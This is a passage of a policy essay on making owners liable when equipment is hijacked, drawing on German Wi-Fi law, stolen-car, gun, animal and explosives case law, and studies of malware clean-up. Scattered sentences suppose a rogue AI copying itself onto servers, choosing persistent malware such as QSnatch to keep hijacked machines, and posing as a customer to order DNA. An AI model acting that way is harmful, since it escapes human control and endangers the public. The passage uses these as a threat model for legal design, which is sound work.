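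Those companies mainly sold protection from the legal risk, and one called itself Sorglosinternet, or "carefree internet". They sent café customers' traffic through an internet address registered to themselves, so that a rights holder who traced an infringement would find the company instead of the café. This moved the liability to a company better able to handle it, but didn't by itself stop any customer from sharing a film.

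### The warning-letter business

Law firms also built a business on the rule. In its comment on the 2017 bill, *Stellungnahme zu dem Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung*, the firm Waldorf Frommer describes many years of enforcing the rights of film, music and publishing clients, including against people who infringed them privately. The technology association Bitkom wrote of "waves" of letters in *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf zur Änderung des TMG* (2017) and expected the reform to end them. No official body seems to have counted the letters.

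A firm that sent 10,000 letters charging €650 each would collect €1.95 million without going to court if 30 percent of the recipients paid to avoid a lawsuit. Each letter after the first would cost little to write.

Before abolishing the liability, Parliament had capped the fee for a first letter at €100 in simple cases of minor infringement, as brainguide's *Haftung des Anschlussinhabers für sein WLAN* explains. But the BGH held in *Dead Island* that offering a work for download is not normally minor, so the cap did little for most people who received these letters.

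### After 2017

Two industry associations surveyed the public two years after the reform and reached opposite conclusions. eco's *WLAN-Gesetz nachbessern, damit Deutschland im internationalen Vergleich aufholen kann* (2019) reports that only 7.9 percent of respondents thought the availability of public Wi-Fi had definitely improved. Bitkom's *Nutzer loben Fortschritte bei öffentlichen WLAN-Hotspots* (2019) reports that 84 percent of hotspot users had noticed an increase.

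The surveys contradict each other less than they seem to, because the eco figure covers only the most emphatic answer, while Bitkom asked only hotspot users and counted those who had noticed any increase. Bitkom partly credited the abolition, while eco thought the new blocking claim and the fear of warning letters were still holding operators back. Neither survey can separate the effect of the law from a trend that had begun earlier, since telecoms companies had opened millions of home routers to their customers before October 2017.

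The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, was also dissatisfied. After the government evaluated the reform, the Bundesrat asked in *Bericht der Bundesregierung zum Dritten Gesetz zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2019) for another revision that would give Germany more hotspots. Removing a liability may not quickly restore the activity it discouraged, especially if owners remember the letters better than they understand the new law.

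### The case for the old duty

Rights holders could reasonably say that owners had to do very little. A household had to set a decent password once, and a business had to do so only after a warning. Nobody had to monitor what other people did online. Owners who complied owed nothing, and those who did not owed a lawyer's fee but no damages for the film. The BGH agreed that the duty was reasonable, because property could not be protected effectively without it.

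The publisher of *Dead Island* also argued that the replacement was inadequate because blocking websites does not stop file sharing between private computers, and newer file-sharing programs no longer depend on particular ports. The BGH rejected this argument because the lower court had found that blocking ports would work, and because a judge could order other measures.

The rights holders' argument is strong for households, which can set a password in five minutes and lose almost nothing by it, but weak for Mc Fadden, because a password would have ended the open access his network existed to provide.

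### Whether the lessons carry over

The German rule probably led owners to close or secure their networks, although nobody seems to have measured how many households set a password because of it. A fee of a few hundred euros appears to have been enough to deter cafés from offering open Wi-Fi, perhaps because they heard of others who had paid it. This is encouraging for owner liability in general, but less so for Buterin's version, in which owners would face an enormous bill after an event that may never happen.

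Putting a password on a Wi-Fi network is also simpler than securing a camera. Owners can see whether their Wi-Fi asks for a password, but not whether their camera's software has a flaw. And a Wi-Fi password doesn't protect the camera from malware that arrives over the internet, as Mirai did.

Liability for hijacked equipment would cause a loss like that of open Wi-Fi only in some cases. Open Wi-Fi is useful to strangers, but a badly secured camera is useful to no stranger except an attacker, so society would lose little if its owner unplugged it. Some equipment, however, such as Tor nodes, university computers and servers that offer free accounts, is useful because its owner lets unknown people use it. If the owners were liable for whatever an AI did with this equipment, some would shut it down and others would demand identification, as the CJEU required of Mc Fadden.

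Law firms could build a claims business like Germany's only if violations were frequent and easy to detect and the fee did not depend on the harm. File sharing met these conditions, and detection was easy because anyone could look up which addresses were offering a song. Buterin's rule covers only catastrophes, so it would not give law firms a steady supply of cases. A legislature would create almost the same conditions if it lowered the threshold to include ordinary botnet attacks and let victims recover a standard fee from each owner. A fee as large as the one in *Dead Island* would make even the owner of a single camera worth pursuing, but it would usually far exceed his share of the damage.

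The German duty to act after a warning may be the part most worth copying. An internet provider could tell an owner that his device was infected, and he would become liable only if he left it connected. This rule would be fairer to households but too slow to stop an AI whose copies spread within days, so the law would still need to impose a duty on owners of GPU servers from the first day.

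## Owner liability for stolen guns, stolen cars and dangerous animals

Courts and legislatures decided when owners must pay for harm done with stolen property long before anyone could hijack a machine remotely. The law treats owners of cars, guns, animals and explosives very differently, though all of these can hurt strangers once they leave the owner's control. The owner of a stolen car often pays nothing, while an Alaskan company had to pay for damage about two miles away after thieves set off its explosives.

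### Keys left in the ignition

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition, expecting a garage attendant to take it inside. Within two hours an unknown person drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. The federal appeals court there held the truck's owner liable and overruled its 1916 decision that a thief's act excused the owner.

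The court relied on a local traffic rule that drivers must lock unattended vehicles. It reasoned that the rule was meant to protect people in the streets, because the city did not make cyclists lock their bicycles. An unlocked bicycle is about as likely to be stolen as an unlocked truck, but a thief can do far more harm with the truck. Breaking the rule was therefore negligent, and the thief's crime was no excuse because the rule existed to prevent the harm that results from such thefts.

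The court said that without a rule of this kind, whether leaving a car unlocked was negligent would depend on the circumstances. Washington's judges also limited owners' liability. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, they refused to hold a company liable for a crash in southern Virginia, many hours after somebody had apparently stolen its truck, because the crash was too remote in time and place. In *Roberts v. Lane*, they found that an owner who had lost a set of keys was not automatically negligent for keeping the same lock. A limit based on time and distance makes some sense for trucks, but an intruder can control a server for months and use it to attack another continent, so the same limit would excuse nearly every owner of hijacked equipment.

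The California Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mary Stanley left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in it, and a thief soon hit a motorcyclist with it. A city ordinance prohibited leaving keys in cars, but it did not apply to civil lawsuits. Justice Roger Traynor compared Stanley with an owner who lends her car to a friend. He reasoned that a lender is not negligent merely because the friend might drive badly, and that leaving a key in a car creates less risk than lending it, because the car may never be stolen. California also capped a lender's liability, so holding Stanley liable could have left a theft victim owing more than a lender would. Traynor thought any wider liability was a matter for the legislature.

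The comparison with lending is not very convincing, since a thief trying to escape probably drives worse than a friend. It fits hijacked equipment even less well, because most car thieves want the car and injure people only incidentally, whereas people who build botnets usually want the machines to attack someone. An owner who can foresee the hijacking can therefore foresee the attack more easily than Stanley could foresee a crash.

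Traynor left room for special circumstances, such as parking in front of a school where irresponsible children might tamper with the car. The California Supreme Court soon found such circumstances in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), where it held that a construction firm had a duty to secure two 26-ton bulldozers, which anyone could start without a key, because they were so dangerous and tempting to meddlers. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), the court restored a jury's verdict against defendants who had left a truck unlocked with the keys inside. But a California appeals court still applied the general rule to an ordinary car in *Archer v. Sybert* (1985).

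English judges have mostly reached the same result as California's. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a driver left a minibus unlocked in a lay-by at about 2:30 pm, with the key in it, for a colleague to collect eight minutes later. The colleague was ill and never came. The depot knew the bus was still there, but nobody fetched it, and at about 11:15 pm a thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal held that the bus company had owed the cyclist no duty of care. It followed its 1986 decision about a bus station where about 35 buses were left unguarded and ready to drive away.

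The court had been more generous to a victim in 1982. According to Commercial Motor's *Key decision for LT* (1982), it made London Transport pay £562 for damage a stolen bus did to a journalist's car. It did not, however, require locks on every bus. The outcome in *Topp* seems hard to defend on grounds of cost, since the company could have prevented the death by sending someone to remove the key.

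### Germany's middle way

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), the keeper of a car, usually the person who runs it at his own expense, is strictly liable for harm it does on the road. If somebody uses the car without his knowledge or consent, the keeper remains liable only if the unauthorised use was his fault, according to teaching notes from the University of Augsburg. A keeper who left the key in the ignition is therefore still liable, along with the thief.

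Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, explained that under a similarly worded rule the keeper stays liable only if he was at fault, but the liability itself remains strict. If a thief takes a car because the keeper was careless, the victim does not also have to prove that anyone drove it badly.

This is the most useful model among the car cases for a law on hijacked equipment. If an AI took over a server that its owner had patched and monitored properly, the owner would owe nothing. If the owner had ignored a known flaw for ten months, he would owe damages without any argument about whether he should have foreseen that particular attack. A legislature would have to decide whether the victim must prove that the owner was careless or the owner must prove that he was careful. It would be sensible to put the burden on large owners, because the evidence would be in their own records,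 but households often have no such records.

### Making the car harder to steal

The European Union reduced car theft by requiring manufacturers to fit an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. Before that, thieves could often start a car by connecting its ignition wires.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, measured how engine immobilizers affected the theft of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. The device became standard in different models in different years, which let them separate its effect from general trends in theft and from thieves' preference for cars of a certain age. A car with the device was 72 percent less likely to be stolen. Thieves partly switched to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26 percent, although this estimate is imprecise.

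The version published three years later, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall fall in theft at 40 percent after allowing for that switch. It calculates that preventing one theft meant fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention programmes, also rates immobilisers in Australia as effective. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* is more cautious, finding that security had a marked effect on vehicle crime but did not work everywhere and was not the only cause of the decline.

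Car owners had done little on their own to prevent theft. In a 2005 survey, almost 90 percent of Dutch car owners reported having no security device except those that came with the car. Of the cars on sale in 2012 that were built before immobilisers became standard, at most 10 percent had one. These owners risked losing their own cars, a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over a stranger's injuries, though theft insurance must have made them less worried. Their inaction is another reason for lawmakers to start with the makers of cameras and routers.

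Just as thieves switched to older cars, attackers who cannot get into new routers can search for old ones, and software can do this faster than a thief can search a street. But in the Netherlands the displacement to older cars was smaller than the protective effect, and it should fade as owners scrap those cars. Thieves got around the device about ten years after it appeared, when they learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

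The United States did not require immobilisers, and twenty years after they came onto the market only about a third of its cars had one, compared with almost 90 percent in the Netherlands. Hyundai and Kia sold many of their cheaper models in the United States without them. After social media videos showed how easily anyone could start these cars, thefts rose sharply, and owners, insurers and cities sued the two manufacturers. Cities including Seattle argued that the companies had created a public nuisance by leaving out a cheap part that most of their competitors fitted, and that the public was paying for the resulting crime.

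The car owners were the claimants in these lawsuits. Like buyers of a camera with a factory password, they had bought a product with a weakness they could not see. The manufacturers settled the owners' class action and offered a free software update that made the cars harder to start without a key. Owners had to take their cars to a dealer to get the update, so the repair depended on both the manufacturers and the owners, as in Shavell's account of joint care.

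### Guns and locked storage

Gun owners face a duty much closer to the one Buterin proposes, because many American states punish them for storing a weapon carelessly. Child-access laws make it an offence to store a gun where a minor can get hold of it, and some require owners to lock up guns or ammunition. According to a July 2024 RAND count cited by The Journalist's Resource, 27 states and Washington, D.C., prohibited negligent storage, and another nine prohibited only recklessly providing a gun to a child. Recklessness requires that the owner was aware of the risk, while negligence requires only that he should have been.

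A law on hijacked equipment could also use a recklessness standard. This would work much like a duty to act after a warning, since it would spare owners who had never heard of botnets.

RAND, an American research organisation, has spent ten years assessing whether gun laws work. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its main review, which covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, the edition gives RAND's highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that child-access laws reduce firearm suicides, unintentional shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. Few other policies have been rated as highly. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave the second-highest rating, "moderate", to the evidence that background checks on private sales reduce homicides and that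 a minimum purchase age of 21 reduces suicides among young people.

The ratings describe how consistently studies point in one direction, so a high rating can go with a small effect. RAND researchers' published estimates of the effect's size combine all ages and all types of firearm death. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* used changes in state law between 1970 and 2016 and found a 97 percent probability that the death rate had fallen six years after a child-access law took effect. RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) estimates the fall at 6 percent. A second analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, also estimates 6 percent, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 9 percent.

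| Outcome | Who | RAND's finding on child-access laws |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm suicides | Children and adolescents | Supportive evidence of a reduction |
| Unintentional shootings | Children and adolescents | Supportive evidence of a reduction |
| Firearm homicides | Children and adolescents | Supportive evidence of a reduction |
| All firearm deaths | All ages | About 6 percent lower |

About 39,000 Americans died of gunshots each year at the time of the research, so a 6 percent reduction would mean roughly 2,300 fewer deaths a year if no state already had such a law. That is a large benefit for a rule that requires owners to lock up their guns. Schell, one of the RAND researchers, told OPB that he did not know why this law seemed so effective. Owners may lock up their guns because they fear prosecution or because a new law reminds them that children find guns, or the law may persuade some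 families not to keep a gun at all.

The evidence is encouraging for rules that require a simple precaution that owners can check themselves. It is less informative about damages, because these gun-storage laws mostly penalize the careless storage itself and do not depend on a victim tracing the gun and suing. Simple precautions may also work less well against AI. A locked drawer stops most small children, and a changed password stopped Mirai, but an AI could act more like a burglar with tools, trying one weakness after another.

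Civil liability for stolen guns is less certain than liability under the storage laws. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a homeowner could owe a duty of care to a police officer shot with a gun taken from her house. The man who took it had a history of violence, and she had allowed him into the house unsupervised. What she knew about him gave her a specific reason to expect harm, as with Traynor's car outside a school. The claim would have been much harder to win if an unknown burglar had taken the gun, and no general American rule makes gun owners strictly liable for what thieves do. Victims also cannot easily sue the manufacturer, as the cities sued Kia, because a 2005 federal law protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

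### Tigers, dogs and horses

The law is much stricter with people who keep wild animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species must pay for any damage it does, however careful the keeper was. A zoo is therefore liable for damage done by an escaped tiger even if the cage met every standard. A species counts as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained.

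A narrower rule covers dogs, horses and other domestic animals, whose keeper is strictly liable only if three conditions hold. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it happened. The likelihood or severity must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must have known about the characteristic.

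In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened horses in a field at night, and they broke out and collided with a car on a main road. Nobody had shown that the owners were careless, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held them liable by three votes to two because they knew that frightened horses often bolt.

Under the Act, an animal's owner is a keeper even while someone else has it, and a person who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. The keeper has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or the victim accepted the risk, and sometimes if the victim was trespassing. The Act has no separate defence for a stranger's deliberate act, so if a vandal opened the tiger's cage, the zoo would probably have to pay.

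The rule for domestic animals suggests how a law might treat ordinary devices. A camera that an internet provider has reported as infected is like a dog that has already bitten someone, because its owner can no longer claim that it seemed harmless. The horses in *Mirvahedy* are a worse precedent for owners. Everyone who connects a device to the internet knows in a general way that hackers take over devices, and under reasoning like that in *Mirvahedy*, this might be enough to make them liable. The close vote in that case shows how hard it is to decide when an owner should be liable.

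### Eighty thousand pounds of explosives

The court decision most similar to Buterin's proposal came from Alaska. At 2:47 a.m. on 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine north of Anchorage. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives a day or two earlier. The blast damaged homes and other buildings within two miles, and some farther away. A seismic station about 30 miles away recorded a magnitude of 1.8.

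In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held Yukon Equipment, which ran the explosives magazine, and DuPont, which leased it, strictly liable. The companies pointed out that the federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives, and that the magazine apparently complied with federal rules. The court thought this made no difference, because a company that stores explosives creates an unusual risk for the benefit of its own business, and the neighbours' only connection with that business was the damage it did to them.

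The companies also argued that the thieves' crime should end their liability. The court disagreed, finding that the explosion was not a highly extraordinary result of storing explosives, because thieves sometimes destroy premises to cover their tracks. The companies also knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives. The harm was also the kind that makes stored explosives dangerous.

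The Alaskan court discussed two tests from the *Restatement of Torts*. The 1938 version imposed strict liability for an activity if even the utmost care could not remove its risk of serious harm and the activity was not "a matter of common usage". Storing explosives qualified because few people do it. The later version has six factors, including the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, and the activity's value to the community. The judges thought at least five of the six were present, but they refused to use this test for explosives because weighing so many factors would raise the same questions as a negligence trial. Justice Rabinowitz agreed with the result but preferred the six factors. A few states, such as Colorado, made the owner of stored explosives strictly liable only if the place was unsuitable.

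This decision differs from *Topp* mainly because of the kind of property involved. Cars kill many more people than stored explosives, but nearly everyone drives or depends on people who do, whereas the tiger and the explosives endanger neighbours who keep neither. Foreseeability doesn't explain the difference, because the theft of a bus left unlocked for nine hours is at least as foreseeable as a theft from an explosives magazine. Fletcher's test of fairness also separates cars from tigers and explosives in this way.

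### A router, a rack of AI chips and a gene synthesiser

Wherever the law makes an owner strictly liable for property that got loose, the danger is well known and unusual, few people own such things, and the owner has effective custody, meaning he can keep the thing in and other people out. The table applies these three criteria to a home router, a rack of AI chips and a gene synthesiser, a laboratory machine that builds DNA from a sequence on a computer.

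| Equipment | Known and unusual danger | Few owners | Effective custody | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | No, one router adds very little to an attack | No, most households have one | Poor, since the owner cannot see an intruder | An unlocked bicycle |
| Rack of AI chips | Partly, and more so since researchers built AI worms | Yes for a full rack, no for a single chip | Good, if the owner also controls the software | A bulldozer anyone can start |
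| Gene synthesiser | Yes, it could make parts of a dangerous virus | Yes, mainly laboratories and companies | Good, since it can work offline in a locked room | Stored explosives |

A router has none of the three features. The reasoning in *Ross* would hardly support even a negligence claim, because the court distinguished trucks from bicycles by how much harm a thief could do with each. A legislature could still make router owners liable by requiring them to install updates and allowing victims to sue owners who failed to do so. Lawmakers can also impose a duty without letting victims sue, as San Francisco did with its rule on car keys.

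AI chips are harder to classify. Explosives are dangerous in themselves, while a rack of chips, like Stanley's parked car, does nothing harmful until someone misuses it, in this case by running harmful software. Racks are also becoming ordinary business equipment. Many home computers contain a chip that can run a small model, so a rule for every such chip would cover millions of households. But a full rack gives an intruder much more power than most machines do, as a 26-ton bulldozer gives a meddler more power than a car does. *Richardson* suggests that a court could require the rack's owner to take reasonable care against intruders without a new statute, but it does not support making a careful owner pay.

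Strict liability would fit racks better if a hijacked one caused a catastrophe that showed owners everywhere what could happen. The companies in *Yukon* knew of six earlier break-ins. Until something like that happens with AI chips, the German rule for car keepers seems a better match than the rule for explosives.

The gene synthesiser is the strongest candidate. Its danger is easy to describe, its owners are mostly professionals, and a virus made with it would be exactly the harm people fear from it. But a hijacker controlling the machine over a network would still need someone, or a laboratory robot, to collect the DNA, assemble it and grow the virus. The machine's owner would often have other chances to notice the misuse. An AI might also find it easier to pose as a customer and order DNA from a company, and a rule about hijacked equipment would not apply then because nothing would have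 been hijacked.

Good custody also weakens one argument for strict liability. If a laboratory can remove nearly all the risk by disconnecting its synthesiser from the internet, ordinary negligence law may be enough under the *Restatement* test, because a laboratory that leaves the machine connected has plainly failed to take reasonable care. The Animals Act, by contrast, makes a tiger's keeper strictly liable even though a strong cage can hold the animal. That rule makes sense if the law is also meant to make people consider whether they need a tiger at all. Under strict liability, a hospital laboratory might similarly decide to buy its DNA from a specialist company instead of keeping a synthesiser, which would leave fewer machines to hijack.

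## Whether households and small firms can secure their devices

The fairness of Buterin's rule depends partly on what ordinary owners can do to secure their devices, because it is hard to defend making people pay for a hijacking they could not have prevented. A laboratory can disconnect its gene synthesiser and lock the door, but a router must stay online to be useful, and most people who own one do not know what software it runs.

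### What an owner can and cannot do

Almost anyone can take four precautions, though each has gaps.

| Precaution | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the factory password | Malware that guesses passwords, as Mirai did | Software flaws that let an intruder in without a password |
| Leave automatic updates on | Attacks through flaws the maker has fixed | Devices that receive no updates, and flaws the maker has not yet fixed |
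| Replace a device past its support period | Attacks through flaws the maker will never fix | Owners who don't know support has ended or cannot afford a new device |
| Respond to a warning | A hijacking already under way | Harm done before the warning, and warnings owners don't see or trust |

Ordinary owners cannot repair firmware, the software built into a device, because normally only the maker has the code and the means to install a new version. Owners also cannot detect malware that leaves the device working. The Berkeley researchers' infected video recorder, for example, used too little extra electricity for anyone to notice.

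*Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website through which Japanese researchers tried to give owners the information they lack. The site checks a visitor's internet connection for devices with known weaknesses. It also checks whether the visitor's address has recently contacted the researchers' decoy devices, which would suggest that malware on that connection is trying to spread. In 27 months, the site warned 417 of its 114,747 users about a vulnerable device and 171 about an infection.

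Only 67 of the people with infections came back for another check, and 59 of them had improved. Of those with vulnerable devices, 151 came back and 75 had improved. The researchers could confirm that fewer than a quarter of the warnings led to an improvement, although some owners may have fixed the problem without returning. Among surveyed people whose repairs the researchers could not confirm, 56 percent said they had tried to do something. Most of those who tried but did not finish could not identify the device or work out how to operate it. Of those who had not tried, 30 percent said they didn't know how. Some also mentioned the cost when the advice was to buy a new device.

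These people had sought out a security check, so they were probably more careful than average. The check can also miss malware that does not spread actively, such as a program that quietly passes other people's traffic through a home connection.

### The Dutch clean-up trials

The best evidence on how owners respond to warnings comes from an experiment that Çetin and colleagues ran with a Dutch internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider emailed 40 customers and quarantined another 40, so their browsers showed only a page explaining the infection and a few dozen permitted websites. It told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks.

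| Group | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92 percent | 26 hours |
| Email | 77 percent | 74 hours |
| No warning | 74 percent | 66 hours |

The email made no measurable difference. Quarantine cleared the infection in only about seven more households out of every forty, because most infections disappeared anyway. Some owners probably removed the Mirai malware by accident when they switched off a camera.

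Restarting a device does not fix the weakness that let the malware in. In the researchers' laboratory, Mirai reinfected a restarted router in less than two minutes on average. Yet only 5 percent of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial were reinfected in the next five months. The researchers could not explain the low rate.

Many customers fixed the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run antivirus software on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. About 40 percent said they had disconnected a device, which is effective but leaves the owner unable to use it. Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the warning, only one mentioned updating a device's software.

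Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran a second trial with 177 customers and asked 95 of them what they had done. The warning listed five steps: identify the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. Of the 50 warned customers who answered, 46 had taken at least one step but only 12 had taken all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32 percent, though receiving the warning mattered more than the number of steps. Only 11 of the 50 mentioned a reason for acting that involved other people, and about half of the quarantined customers wanted their internet back.

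This trial is also the best evidence that owners can identify the infected device. Only 8 of the 95 customers felt unable to. The researchers could check 36 customers' answers against Shodan, a search engine for devices exposed to the internet, and 35 matched. But a third of the customers named a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists, so this group was probably more skilled than most households. A fault in the provider's mail server also left only 16 people in the email group, too few to show whether email works.

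Owners can also repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) studied customers running servers that attackers could use to amplify a flood of traffic. Of those quarantined, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those emailed and slightly more than half of those who got no notice.

The results are worse for malware that survives a restart. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) found that about 30 percent of infections with QSnatch, which targets network storage devices, remained after 180 days. Mirai therefore gives an optimistic picture of how well owners can remove malware, and a rogue AI that wanted to keep control of hijacked machines would have good reason to use malware that persists as QSnatch does.

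### Why ignoring the advice can make sense

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that it is rational for users to reject most security advice, which may explain why owners don't secure their devices. Following the advice takes a lot of effort and protects users from losses that are usually small. The advice also keeps getting longer, while its benefit is mostly speculative.

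He was writing about people protecting themselves, for example by choosing strong passwords. His argument is even stronger for hijacked cameras, since most of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose again that a camera has a 2 percent chance of joining an attack and that securing it takes half an hour of the owner's time, worth $10. Even at the Berkeley researchers' high estimate of $13.50 per hijacked device, the owner's expected loss is 27 cents, so an owner who considers only his own costs will not secure the camera.

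The Dutch results fit this account. Customers could ignore an email, and those who received one did no better than those who received nothing. Customers who lost their connection acted quickly because doing nothing now had consequences for them. Quarantine affects every infected customer immediately, whereas a lawsuit would be much rarer and come much later, so the success of quarantine is weak evidence that liability would work.

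### Small firms without IT staff

Small firms have more at stake than households and some money to spend. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Most had basic protections such as up-to-date malware protection (81 percent) and a policy requiring strong passwords (74 percent), but only 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

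Micro businesses, which have one to nine employees, rarely have a security specialist. The person most responsible for security worked in an IT role in only 3 percent of them, and was more often the chief executive or the owner. But 44 percent paid an outside company for security, up from 39 percent a year earlier, and 64 percent of businesses with 10 to 49 employees did the same. A small firm will find it harder to argue that it had no way to secure its devices when many firms its size pay for help.

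Small firms also have little financial reason to do more. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0. Among micro and small businesses, 95 percent of these breaches cost no more than £4,000. Herley's argument therefore applies to many firms as well as households.

The survey probably makes small owners look better prepared than they are. It excludes sole traders, and a firm with a password policy may not enforce it. One business in five did not know whether it had insurance against cyber attacks, even though the interviewer had asked for the person most responsible for security. The questions mostly concern office systems, so a firm could give reassuring answers while still using a ten-year-old security camera.

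### KadNap and unsupported routers

When owners do not install updates, their devices can be hijacked for botnets such as KadNap, which researchers described in March 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, had noticed in August 2025 that more than 10,000 Asus routers were communicating with the same few servers. The botnet grew to a daily average of about 14,000 devices, 60 percent of them in the United States. Its operators sell access through a service called Doppelganger, whose customers use the routers to disguise attacks such as password guessing.

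The malware schedules a task on the router that downloads its script again every hour. It also hides the addresses of its control servers in a peer-to-peer network like those used for file sharing, where each machine holds only part of the information and forwards requests to others. Defenders therefore cannot easily list the servers and block them.

Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs told Ars Technica (*14,000 routers are infected by malware that's highly resistant to takedowns*, 2026) that KadNap's operators exploited flaws that router owners had left unpatched. He thought it unlikely that they were using flaws unknown to the maker. If he is right, most of these owners could have kept the malware out by installing an update, which makes KadNap a better case for owner liability than Mirai, which mostly infected devices sold with bad passwords.

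Black Lotus Labs advises owners to restart their routers regularly, install updates and replace any router its maker no longer supports. The FBI has also warned owners about unsupported routers. In 2018, when malware called VPNFilter infected large numbers of devices, the FBI asked owners around the world to restart them, which is cheaper than replacing them. Black Lotus Labs also tells households to check whether their devices are contacting public file-sharing servers, which very few people would know how to do. A court that treated published advice as the standard of care would have to leave out steps like that one.

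Lumen blocked all traffic on its network to and from KadNap's control servers. This protected everyone whose traffic Lumen carried, without any owner having to do anything.

### Four owners who might not deserve to pay

The most serious objection to making small owners liable is that nobody should have to pay for what they could not have prevented. How far this objection applies depends on the device.

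When a household's router belongs to its internet provider, the provider writes or approves the updates and can install them remotely, as Deutsche Telekom apparently did. If an AI gets in through a flaw in the firmware, the household has done nothing wrong and the provider should pay. The household should be responsible only for the settings it controls, such as the password.

The BADBOX 2.0 botnet consists largely of cheap Android devices, many of which came with malware already installed. A family that buys an infected TV box cannot fix it by changing the password, and resetting it could restore the malware. Until someone warns them, the objection that households cannot secure their devices is completely convincing. Once warned, they can unplug the box. If they keep using it to watch football, it is fair to hold them responsible for any harm it causes after that, though they should be able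 to recover its price from the seller.

A camera whose maker has gone out of business is harder to judge. Its owner cannot patch it, but he can still prevent a hijacking by replacing it. He may not know that he should, because a closed company will not email its customers and the camera works as well as it did before. Laws that make manufacturers state a support period in advance would help, since the owner could note the end date when he buys the device. Without such a date or a warning, it would be unfair to expect him to know that the camera needs replacing.

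The objection is weakest for a dental practice with eight employees and no IT staff. The practice runs a business, holds patients' records and can hire a contractor, as 44 percent of British micro businesses do. Cost is still a constraint. A small health and social care firm told DSIT's interviewers that it couldn't just say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems". But a practice that cannot afford to replace an old X-ray computer can usually keep it off the internet. It should have to show that it did this, or that it hired someone competent to decide whether to.

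In three of these cases, the owner could eventually do something, even if he could not fix the device. So the objection is a reason to limit when owners should become liable and what they should have to do, but not to excuse small owners altogether.

### A duty that starts with a warning

The simplest reply to the objection is to make owners liable only after someone has warned them, as German courts did with businesses that offered Wi-Fi. The Dutch evidence suggests that an email should not count as a warning. Çetin and colleagues interviewed 16 customers in the trial's email group, and only half remembered receiving one. Some customers who did not read the warning suspected a scam. Everyone they interviewed from the quarantine group remembered the warning. Legislators could therefore make the duty begin when the provider interrupts the connection and explains why.

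Quarantine also produces a record of what the owner did next. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied a provider that quarantined 1,208 customers 1,736 times in seven months of 2017. Customers could release themselves the first two times, so staff mostly didn't need to get involved at first. An owner who clicks the release button without doing anything else has little excuse if attackers use his camera against a hospital the following week. A fair rule would give another chance to an owner who made an honest mistake, such as running antivirus software on the wrong machine.

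The larger problem is that most owners would never receive a warning. The Dutch provider relied on a daily list of infected addresses from a nonprofit organisation, and that list contained only about a tenth of the infected customers that the researchers could see. Providers also have little reason to look for more infections, because around half of the quarantined customers called the help desk and some threatened to leave. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) predicts that the same weak incentives will limit NOTICE, a Japanese government programme that finds vulnerable devices and alerts their owners through their providers. A duty on owners that begins with a warning would therefore need a separate duty on providers to warn them.

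Such a rule could also discourage people from checking their devices. Anyone who got a bad result from the Japanese website would count as warned and could be sued, while a neighbour who never checked could not. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only warnings from a provider or a public authority.

### A short list, or firms alone

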